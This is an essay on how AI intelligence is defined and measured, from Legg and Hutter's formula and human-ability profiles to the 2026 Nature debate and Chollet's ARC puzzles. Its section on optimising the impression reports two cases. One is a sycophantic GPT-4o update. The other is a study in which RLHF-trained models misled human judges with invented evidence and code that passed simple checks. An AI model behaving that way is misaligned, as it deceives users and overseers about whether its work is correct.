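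The result is a poor guide to how the best models perform, since any list of 131 models must include many that are small or old. The best models got nearly all of Kelly and colleagues' easy questions right when each answer was scored separately. Newer models' answers to the car-wash question are now weak evidence either way, because many people have discussed it online and the answer may be in the models' training data. A new question with the same structure, such as one about taking a bicycle to a repair shop next door, would be a better test.

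Roboticists noticed a similar unevenness decades ago. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed this to natural selection, which has had far longer to improve seeing and walking than abstract reasoning. Abstract reasoning should therefore, he thought, be easier to reproduce. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

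The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for AI. He thinks it mainly describes which problems AI researchers consider worth working on, since they have little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both. Minsky's remark fits the car-wash question better than the paradox does, because the question involves no seeing or walking. People don't notice that they are using knowledge when they realise that a car wash needs a car, so they give machines no credit for having that knowledge and are astonished when one lacks it.

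Whether a profile looks jagged depends on the standard of comparison. As Scientific American points out, people are uneven too, since their reasoning is adaptable but their skulls limit how much they can store. Compared with a pocket calculator, a professor who needs paper to multiply two four-digit numbers has a strange gap in her abilities. But people have organised work around human abilities. A manager does not check whether a new lawyer knows that a car must be present to be washed, so an unexpected gap of that kind in an AI system can do more damage than a well-known human weakness.

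### Learning on the job

Most benchmarks give a model one self-contained task after another, so they don't measure whether it would be better at a job after six months of doing it. Some critics think learning on the job is the main ability current systems lack.

In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. He compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after the first mistake. The teacher can write better instructions for the next student, but nobody learns the saxophone from instructions alone.

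Training sets a model's parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can use a correction that is still in the text it is processing, but it starts a new conversation with the same parameters as before.

A short test would miss improvement over time. Suppose a model does 80 percent of an office's tasks correctly and never improves, while a new employee starts at 60 percent and halves her error rate every two weeks. A test on her first day would rank the model well above her, but she matches the model after two weeks and reaches 97.5 percent after eight.

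Developers have built partial remedies. Many chatbots now save notes about earlier conversations and consult them later, which amounts to giving Patel's next student better instructions. Other systems change the model's parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own training examples from it and train on them. Without the passages in view, the model then answered 47 percent of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5 percent when it had trained on the passages alone. But as it learned new passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described retraining its code-suggestion model on users' reactions, with new versions several times a day. That model learns from all users at once, whereas Patel wanted a system that learns one particular job.

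*Six misconceptions about large language models* (August 2026) still lists persistent online learning, meaning learning during use that lasts, among the things current models lack. Users who correct the same mistake every week have good evidence of this limitation in the systems themselves.

It is less clear whether this is a lack of intelligence. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, who could afterwards form almost no new lasting memories of facts and events. Two years later his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. Few people would call him unintelligent, yet he could not have learned a new profession. Whether Patel's argument is about intelligence or only about usefulness depends on whether "intelligence" means the ability to learn or the abilities Molaison kept.

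### Knowing how the system works

The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they tend to regard it as just computation. Language models are especially open to this reaction because one sentence is enough to explain that they learn to predict the next word. Critics of Chen and colleagues object that human and machine behaviour should not count equally as evidence of intelligence, since engineers designed the machine and know its operating principle, while nobody fully understands the human mind.

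*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) replies that critics of this kind misunderstand optimisation. A simple objective can require complicated means. For example, working out who committed the murder in a detective story helps to predict the name that follows "the murderer was" near the end. Sutskever has used this kind of example to argue that good prediction requires a model of the world. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, however long it was trained.

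Knowing that a system is a neural network that predicts words does not settle the dispute. That is true of both the weakest and the strongest language models, so it cannot explain why one solves research problems and another barely manages addition. A detailed account of a model's method is much more useful. Once people knew that Clever Hans was watching faces, for example, they could predict when he would fail. Similarly, if researchers find that a model multiplies numbers by a rule that breaks down beyond a certain length, its users learn something about its ability.

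*Six misconceptions about large language models* criticises both extremes. It argues that current models have substantial functional understanding in limited domains, and cites their systematic generalisation and multi-step reasoning as evidence. But it says they lack humanlike understanding based on experience, because they have no body and no stable internal state of the right kind.

### What counts against the system

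Mistakes on easy questions and failures to remember last week's correction are evidence about the system, while the AI effect is a fact about the observer. Surprise at a jagged profile reflects both, because the system's errors are real but the user expected a human pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

Researchers can separate objections to an answer from objections to its source by keeping the answer the same and changing who people believe produced it. Rubin, Li and colleagues used this method to study emotional support in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). An AI system wrote all the replies, and participants rated them as more empathic when they believed a person had written them. The system's ability could not explain the difference, because only the label had changed. People may have better reasons to care about the source of sympathy than about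 the source of a correct sum, so the result may not apply to judgements of intelligence. But the same method would work there. If judges still object to an answer when they don't know who produced it, their objection is probably to the answer itself.

### The ELIZA effect

People can also credit a program with far more understanding than it has. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist mainly by turning statements into questions. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Some users still believed that it understood them. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people."

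The ELIZA effect is the tendency to read understanding into a computer's words. Hofstadter's simplest example is a cash machine that displays "THANK YOU", which a naive customer might take for gratitude. The effect can persist even in people who know how the program works.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that some users tried to trick ELIZA into showing it was only a machine, while many others avoided questions that would make it talk nonsense. Those who avoided such questions were in effect testing it only on what it could handle. Conversation is therefore a weak test of intelligence unless the person is trying to find where the system fails, as interrogators in a Turing test are supposed to do.

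Højer and colleagues use the term "seeming intelligence" for a user's perception, based on interaction, that a system is intelligent. Mitchell attributes part of this perception to fluent language, chatbots' use of "I", and the name "artificial intelligence". Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had preferred "complex information processing", which is less likely to suggest a personality.

How others present a system also affects how people judge it, even though the presentation does not change the system. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked participants which of 40 mental capacities language models have, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Participants who had first seen messages presenting the models as companions attributed more of these capacities to the models than other participants did.

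### Optimising the impression

Like a benchmark score, a user's impression of intelligence is a proxy that developers can optimise. They do so, often unintentionally, when they train chatbots on people's choices between answers. People may choose an answer because it is correct, but also because it is confident, well organised or flattering.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to agree with users and praise them. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that the new signal had probably weakened the signals that limited sycophancy.

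An agreeable manner can also change how people compare a system with other people. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 592 participants discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI system. Those who talked to the sycophantic one expected that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them. The difference was small (0.18 standard deviations), and the question was about feeling understood rather than intelligence. But people often take feeling understood as a sign that the listener understands.

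In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgements of correctness. RLHF is the usual way of training a model on human preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were right, then compared these verdicts with the known solutions. The model's tasks were answering questions about long texts and writing short programs.

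After the preference training, the models were no better at either task, but people thought they were. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and by 18 on the programming task. On the reading task, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks people tended to run.

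The short time limit probably made the participants easier to mislead, although many users spend even less time checking an answer. Running a program on difficult cases, or checking a quotation against its source, gives better evidence than only reading the reply. Without such checks, a user may be impressed by a system because it was trained to give answers that people like.

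## Rival definitions of intelligence and what each would measure

Two people can see the same answers from a system and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they mean different things by the word. Psychologists have disagreed about its meaning for at least a century. In 1921 the Journal of Educational Psychology asked leading researchers to define intelligence, and fourteen replied. Lewis Terman, who had adapted a French intelligence test for American children, called it the ability to think abstractly. V. A. C. Henmon called it the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person already has. Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity". Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked two dozen experts the same question in 1986, and the answers again varied widely.

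Whether a person or a model counts as intelligent can depend on the definition. A child who learns fast but knows little is very intelligent by Woodrow's definition but not by Henmon's. A language model that cannot retain a correction from the week before does poorly by Woodrow's definition, but it does well by Henmon's if it has learned much of what is on the web.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists 71 definitions: 35 from psychologists, 18 from AI researchers, and 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts. Legg and Hutter thought many of them meant the same thing in different words. They picked out three recurring features: an individual interacts with an environment, tries to succeed at something there, and can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They combined these into their own definition,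 that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out abilities that many of the 71 definitions they collected mention, such as reasoning, memory and imagination. They regard these abilities as means to success, so a system that succeeded without them would still count as intelligent. Someone who agrees with Terman that intelligence is abstract thinking has no reason to accept that. Counting definitions can't settle the disagreement, because it shows only how people use the word.

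### Success across environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence into a formula. An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each right guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of throws and one head in only 32 percent, so a player who notices the bias should guess two instead.

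An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and it is never more than 1. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment μ. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A string recording a trillion random coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string. Each extra bit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight.

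Environments must be weighted unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to weight them by simplicity because they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts, a preference known as Occam's razor. Intelligence tests reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

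The formula sensibly gives Deep Blue a very low score, because chess is only one environment, its rules take a fairly long program to write down, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that a simple program that records which action has earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. They are much less sure how people would score, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they allow that some learning algorithms might score higher than humans.

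#### How the ranking can flip

A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Two hypothetical agents each get a reward of either 1 or 0 in each of three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3, and no reward in any other environment.

| Environment | Weight | Weight on another machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
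|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

On the original machine, agent A scores 0.5 and agent B scores 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. On a machine whose language makes the third environment the easiest to describe and the first the hardest, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.75, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they took some comfort from a theorem that switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. In this example, no length changes by more than two bits. Two bits are a negligible part of the length of a million-bit program, but the weights depend on 2^(−K), so a two-bit change in K always changes a weight by a factor of four, however complex the environment.

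*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that gives no reward forever after the action AIXI takes first, and full reward forever after any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. AIXI's score falls almost to 0, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. They also prove that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

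Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, and a natural choice of machine might avoid the problem. But nobody has found a way to say which machine is natural. One could require that its programs translate briefly into those of some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in most environments anyway. That is plausible for agents far better than all others, but less reassuring for two language models with different strengths, which are more like A and B.

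*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises the separate problem that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. Much of what people value in an expert, such as skill at surgery or diplomacy, presumably involves environments far above 100 bits.

#### From the formula to a test

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ either. Legg and Hutter defend their uncomputable definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter think it better to define the idea properly and accept that every test of it is imperfect. Their argument anticipates a problem with benchmarks, which people have often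 treated as definitions of intelligence.

A practical version would sample environments. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building one is not straightforward. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose that a program generate games at random, with simpler games more likely. The agent gets a fixed amount of time for each game and can practise for as much of it as it likes before announcing that it is ready. Only the games it plays after that count. This rewards learning without measuring improvement directly, which an agent could fake by playing badly at first. The score is an average per game, because a total would favour an agent that played at random but extremely fast.

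New games would rule out memorised answers, but developers could still train their agents on other games from the same generator. The language used to write the games would also affect which games come up most often, as the reference machine does in the theory.

Schaul and his colleagues changed the definition as well as the test, limiting the agent's time. Legg and Hutter's formula ignores computing time, so an agent that needs a billion years for each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves instantly. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately, arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person for doing so with a smaller brain. François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he built the ARC puzzles from that definition.

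### A profile of human abilities

A definition based on human abilities doesn't require choosing a reference machine. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and 31 colleagues, defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and strong as a well-educated adult's. To specify those abilities, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory describes a hierarchy with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

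*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and his colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities because their definition concerns digital systems. They made ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 percent, and then adapted tests designed for people to score two OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
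| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. A single benchmark score would hide this unevenness, so the breakdown is more informative than the total.

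The total depends on how the domain scores are combined. Adding them lets a strength in mathematics make up for a lack of memory. If we multiplied the ten scores instead, on the grounds that general intelligence needs every ability, both models would score zero and the result wouldn't show GPT-5's improvement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Psychologists had settled the list of abilities before anyone wanted to use it to evaluate AI, which makes the list hard to tailor to a preferred result. But Hendrycks and his colleagues still had to choose how to weight the scores, how to combine them, and how to adapt the tests to machines.

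Legg and Hutter had already made a more basic objection to giving machines human intelligence tests. The tests assume that the test taker is not a collection of separate programs, each written for one common type of question. That is a safe assumption about a person or even an ape, but a computer could be such a collection, do respectably on the tests, and be nearly useless at anything else. Covering ten domains makes this harder but does not rule it out. The theory may also describe models less well than it describes people, since the language model scores that Ilić and Gignac analysed did not fit it.

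The definition is also stricter than it may sound. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after his operation, would have lost nearly all of the 10 percent for memory storage, so he could not have reached 100 percent. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that they meant the well-educated adult as a standard for machines, not as the minimum for a person to count as intelligent, but then a machine that falls short of the standard might be intelligent too.

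### Levels of performance and generality

If a definition has a single threshold, people have to argue about whether a system has crossed it. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed several levels instead, comparing them to the car industry's levels of self-driving. They separate performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people, from generality, or how many kinds of task it can do that well. They count only what a system can do, not how it does it.

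*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, summarises the levels. A "Competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult across most tasks. An "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo was a Virtuoso as a narrow system. By this scheme, the general systems of 2024 were "Emerging", the level below Competent.

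A system's level depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system attempts ten tasks and its percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 99, 97, 95, 92, 91, 70, 60, 30 and 10. If "most" means six tasks in ten, the system is an Expert, because six of its results are above 90. If it means eight in ten, the system is only Competent. If it means nine in ten, the system falls below Competent. The definition of "most" would matter less for a person, whose results would usually vary less. The level also depends on who chooses the tasks, since ten tasks in mathematics and programming would produce a different level from ten taken from a hospital ward.

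Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and her colleagues recognise only two degrees of generality, narrow and general. They prefer five, described in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This scale would separate a system that can do all office work from one that can only write and translate, but it would still require a list of tasks.

DeepMind has since tried to supply one. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced its framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* on 17 March 2026, along with a public competition to build tests for it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), criticises earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and his colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and for weak comparisons with people. According to Endigest, a site that uses AI to summarise engineering blogs, the framework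 covers ten abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of people, then see where each system falls among the people's results.

Many benchmarks have only a rough estimate of human performance or none, and results from real people would fix that. But the general public would replace the skilled adults that Morris and her colleagues use for comparison, and is a much lower standard for specialist work. A system that beats 90 percent of the public at diagnosing diseases may still be worse than nearly every doctor.

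### Economic definitions

Some people define intelligence by the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The natural test is to give a system real jobs and measure how much of the work it can do. The GDPval benchmark takes a similar approach, with tasks drawn from professional jobs, but it tests separate tasks rather than whole jobs.

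Defining intelligence as the ability to do most economically valuable work is useful to anyone planning for unemployment or tax revenue. But the value of work depends on prices, so a system could stop meeting the definition without losing any ability. Suppose office work earns 60 of every 100 dollars of wages and manual work earns the other 40. A system that can do all the office work but no manual work would qualify. If it then does the office work for a tenth of the old price, and the amount of work stays the same, office work is worth 6 dollars out of 46, or 13 percent of the total, and the system no longer qualifies. Using the prices from before the system arrived would avoid this, but the definition would then measure how useful the system would have been in an economy that no longer exists.

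For a related reason, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks reject profitability as a criterion. By Johnson's account, they argue that general intelligence may produce speed, efficiency and profit, but that these are not what makes it intelligence. Similarly, we don't think a brilliant mathematician becomes less intelligent when she loses her job.

### What the definitions imply for the systems of late 2026

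The published ratings above cover models from 2023 to 2025, so the verdicts below on newer systems, such as GPT-6 Astra, are partly inference.

| Definition | What decides | Verdict on the strongest systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success across environments | Expected reward in all computable environments, with simple ones counting for more | None, because nobody can compute the score and there is no pass mark |
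| Profile of human abilities | Ten domains, compared with a well-educated adult | Not AGI while they cannot store lasting memories, which limits them to about 90% |
| Levels | Percentile among skilled adults across most tasks | Probably higher than the "Emerging" of 2024 if "most" means just over half; unclear if it means nearly all |
| Economic | Share of valuable work that systems do better than people | Not established, since people still do most paid work, including nearly all manual work |

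A company could say its system is an Expert under one reading of the levels while a critic says AGI has not arrived under the profile, and both could be right. Better test results would not settle their disagreement, because they are using different definitions.

### The 2026 dispute in Nature

Chen and colleagues argued in Nature in February 2026 that current systems are generally intelligent. They informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their definition requires both breadth, or ability in several fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, or strong performance within those fields. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think clear cases do not need one. According to Daily Nous, their clear cases are humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which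 lack it.

They spend much of their argument ruling out requirements for general intelligence. They say it cannot require perfection, because people make mistakes and have false memories, or mastery of every task, because no person has that. They argue that it does not require a body either, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also say a system does not need to set its own goals, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked.

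Some commenters on Daily Nous thought that the definition shifted during the argument. Daniel Story pointed out that it refers to human tasks, yet Chen and his colleagues later dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. They could answer that controlling a body is not a cognitive task, though many psychologists would count some of it as one. If they may drop tasks from the list whenever machines fail at them, the conclusion follows too easily. Will Conner objected that Hawking had a body and chose his own goals, so he is a poor example of intelligence without either. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises another shift, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history and expectations.

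Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in Nature that AGI has not arrived, and Marcus published a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and his colleagues of changing the meaning of AGI, which they say originally meant robust, flexible competence in new situations rather than success on a set of known tests. They also argue that developers increasingly train systems on the tests or on very similar material, so the scores exaggerate what the systems can do elsewhere.

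Their history of the term is partly right. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records that Marcus himself defined AGI in 2022 as flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" are at least comparable to a human's. The three also cite Legg and Hutter, and Hendrycks and his colleagues, who included Marcus. GPT-5 was well short of AGI by the Hendrycks group's test. But Legg and Hutter's definition fits the reply's argument poorly. The reply faults Chen and his colleagues for treating behaviour as decisive without regard to the mechanism behind it, yet Legg and Hutter also disregard an agent's internal workings if it performs well in a wide range of environments.

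The reply uses a 1964 experiment to show that behaviour can mislead. Pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with new photographs, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason abstractly. The reply also describes a study by Loru and colleagues (2025), in which language models and people judged how reliable news sources were. Their final verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers.

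Both examples show that one kind of success may not extend to others, but neither shows that researchers have to look inside the system to find this out. Loru and colleagues discovered the models' overconfidence by examining their answers, and someone who gave the pigeons a harder task would soon discover their limits too. The examples therefore support testing a wider range of behaviour, which Chen and his colleagues could accept.

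The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci objects more directly to the comparison with people. In *AI and the human mind* (2026), he writes that language models are known to work by statistically predicting the next piece of text, and that this is enough to explain what they do without any appeal to intelligence. To establish that a system has AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that its known mechanism cannot fully explain.

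He says he does not rule out AGI in principle, but it is hard to see what machine could satisfy him. Everything a computer does follows from its program, its data and its hardware. If neuroscientists completely explained human behaviour in terms of brain cells, the same standard would make people unintelligent too. Explanations in terms of mechanism and intelligence can both be true. A chess program, for example, can win because of its calculations and also because it saw a weakness in its opponent's defence.

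In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating machines differently. Shoppers can recognise real fruit at a glance because almost everything in a grocery that looks like fruit is fruit. If they knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have likewise trained language models to produce text like ours, so humanlike text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. This is a reason to ask for more evidence, but enough evidence could still settle the question, as it would for a shopper who cut the fruit open and tasted it. Maudlin, however, would not accept any amount of good output as sufficient, because a large enough lookup table could produce it.

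### Which disagreements concern facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask whether both sides could agree beforehand on an observation that would settle them. Observation could settle whether models do much worse on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, how often they make mistakes compared with people, and how confident they are when they do. The reply to Chen and his colleagues relies partly on old evidence. As a warning about the Turing test, it cites Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that some judges took for a human years before language models became good. Jones and Bergen's controlled experiments are a better guide to recent models, although they too found that interrogators mostly judged style.

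How much work AI can do is also a factual question. The reply cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is a forecast, so later figures can show whether it was right. It is better evidence of AI's usefulness than of its intelligence. The reply also criticises people who define AGI in economic terms, so Quattrociocchi and his colleagues can consistently use the estimate only as indirect evidence about intelligence, assuming that a flexible system would have found more work to do.

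Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. For example, a list of 100 cognitive tasks might include 20 that any adult can do and 80 specialist tasks, of which a typical person can do five. That person can do 25 tasks in all, while a model that can do 70 of the specialist tasks but only 15 of the common ones can do 85. Chen and his colleagues compare systems with individual humans, and the model can do more than three times as many tasks as the person. Marcus and his colleagues stress reliability, and the model fails at five tasks that any adult can do. More testing would measure the model's total more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether those five failures disqualify the model.

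Whether intelligence requires a body, goals of one's own or a humanlike mechanism is also mainly a matter of definition. Nobody in the dispute thinks that a chatbot has a body. But these requirements can also depend on factual beliefs. For example, someone may believe that a system without a body will never understand certain things, and researchers can test predictions based on that belief. If such a system then passes every test of that understanding, anyone who still requires a body is treating it as part of the meaning of "intelligence".

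Learning speed may be the clearest example. Both sides agree that a language model needs vastly more text than a child to learn a language. Chen and his colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a year. The two do play equally well, but someone who shares Woodrow's view of intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity would still call the faster learner more intelligent.

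## The ARC puzzles, a test built from a definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence and then designed a test to fit the definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how well a system turns what it knows and has practised into skill at new tasks. Like Woodrow, Chollet would call the chess master who learned faster the more intelligent one.

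Chollet explains the idea with chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong human player must have some general ability to learn. A program's skill may instead come from its programmers or from an enormous amount of training data. With enough of either, Chollet writes, developers can give any level of skill to a system that generalises badly. He concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn many new tasks. He therefore rejects the charge that people who dismissed chess programs were changing their standard for intelligence after the programs had met it. In his view, the programs showed the intelligence of the researchers who wrote them.

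### Dividing skill by preparation

In simplified form, Chollet's measure for a single task is

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

A system's intelligence is the average of this over a stated range of tasks. Prior knowledge is what the system knew about the task at the start, and experience is what it had to be shown. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples don't reveal.

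Chollet measures these quantities by the length of computer programs, much as Legg and Hutter measured the complexity of environments. If the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long, and 50 of those bits can be taken from the shortest program that handles only the practice examples, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5. If the practice examples cover every case, the difficulty is 0, and even a perfect score adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence.

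Suppose a learner starts with 20 bits of relevant knowledge, goes through the examples once, which counts as 30 bits of experience, and then scores 80 percent. With the bits expressed as fractions of the 100-bit solution, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8. A second learner starts with the same knowledge but needs to go through the examples six times to reach 80 percent, so the result is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.2. The two would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task. A third learner who reached 80 percent after one pass but started with 70 bits of knowledge would get 0.4.

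The formula omits computing power because Chollet treats efficiency in computation, time and energy separately. Nobody can calculate the measure for a language model, partly for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's, and partly because companies do not publish all their training data. Chollet could not measure preparation, so he needed a test that would limit it.

### How the puzzles follow from the definition

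Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. In an invented example, each first grid contains several shapes and each second grid contains only the largest of them. The solver has to notice this and draw only the largest shape from the new grid.

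*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) describes the format. A grid can have up to 30 cells on each side, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles secret.

Several of these choices come from the formula. Every puzzle has its own rule and the final test puzzles are secret, so solvers have to generalise. They see only a few examples, which limits their experience. The rules rely on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, counting and simple geometry, so that being well read gives a solver no advantage. Pfister and Jud point out that his list of core knowledge omits logical operations such as AND and OR, which some puzzles need.

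However, the score is just the share of puzzles solved, regardless of how many similar puzzles a system practised on before the test. Chollet could limit the examples inside each puzzle, but he could not stop a company from generating a million puzzles of its own and training a model on them. That practice counts against the model under his definition of intelligence, but it does not lower the published score.

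### From 21 percent to 100

The best program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved 21 percent of the secret puzzles. The record rose to 30 percent by 2023 and 53.5 percent in 2024, when Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a new competition, ARC Prize. ARC Prize has since become a non-profit foundation that runs the tests.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on another set of 100 puzzles. ARC Prize calls this set semi-private because the puzzles are unpublished but testers have to send them to the companies' computers. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, but said the test was not an acid test for AGI. Ten entries on ARC Prize's *Results* page now share a score of exactly 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so the test no longer separates the best models. Any puzzles that all ten miss may be faulty.

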